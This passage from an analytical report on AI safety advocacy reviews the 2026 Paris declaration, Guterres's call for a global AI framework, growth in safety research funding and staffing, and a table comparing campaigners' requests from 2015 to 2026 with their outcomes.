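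Sources differ on the number of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text doesn't. Without verification, outsiders would have to trust that a promise to be able to shut a model down was being kept.

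Two weeks later, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers accountable (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). One of the "godfathers of AI" had made the same comparison in October.

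His timetable shows how far governments are behind the campaigners. The Global Call for AI Red Lines had asked governments to agree on firm limits by the end of 2026. Guterres hoped for a framework by late 2027, and a secretary-general can't compel anyone to write it. In the same speech to the Security Council, he again asked countries to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, eleven years after AI researchers had asked for a ban.

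### Money and people for safety research

The call for research in the January 2015 letter was met sooner than any later appeal. By July the Future of Life Institute had divided about $7 million, most of it from Musk, among 37 projects. Musk and the organisers both tied the money to the letter, so there is little doubt that the two were connected.

In 2023 it was less clear whether research followed from the warnings. The US National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million in grants for safe AI that autumn, but it had invited applications before the pause letter appeared. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible the following May, but a total of promises made after warnings would still include the full commitment.

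AI safety research had also been growing for years. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that papers on AI safety more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, reaching about 2% of all AI research. An increase after 2023 could therefore simply continue that trend.

Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, while the number of people in policy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500. The faster growth in policy work is consistent with the warnings of 2023 having had an effect, because by then there were institutes to advise and bills to draft. But the estimates depend on which organisations McAleese counted, and they predate the warnings of 2026.

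Spending on safety is harder to add up, partly because the labs seldom publish theirs. Open Philanthropy, the largest private funder, spent about $46 million on it in 2023, and early in 2025 it offered $40 million for technical research in a single round. Britain's institute has a budget of about £66 million a year. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which had grown to £27 million by February 2026. Technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other AI infrastructure. If that total were only $200 billion, the British institute's annual budget would be less than 0.05 per cent of it.

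### Requests and outcomes

| Request | Outcome by early December 2026 | Evidence that the warning helped |
|---|---|---|
| More safety research (January 2015) | Grants within six months | Strong: the donor funded the letter's programme |
| Ban on autonomous weapons (July 2015) | No treaty | None |
| Six-month pause (March 2023) | No lab paused | None |
| Audits and tracking of powerful AI (March 2023) | US reporting order, since revoked; EU duties in force | Moderate: EU lawmakers cited the letter |
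| Extinction risk as a global priority (May 2023) | British institute and Bletchley summit | Strong: Sunak quoted it |
| Protection for whistle-blowers (June 2024) | Partly in California's SB 53 | Moderate: an earlier bill had similar terms |
| Red lines by the end of 2026 (September 2025) | No agreement | None |
| Prohibition on superintelligence (October 2025) | No such law | None |
| US support for tools to pace AI (July 2026) | Incident channel with China | Weak: mostly timing |
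| Outside evaluators in every lab (September 2026) | Voluntary accord on external auditors | Moderate: Amodei signed it, but the terms are weaker |

Governments have been more willing to fund research and require disclosure than to limit what companies may build. This doesn't mean campaigners should ask for less. Lawmakers may have been willing to grant the modest requests without the warnings, in which case the warnings achieved little. A drastic request can also make a modest one look reasonable. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before he signed SB 53, and he might have vetoed SB 53 if it had reached him first.
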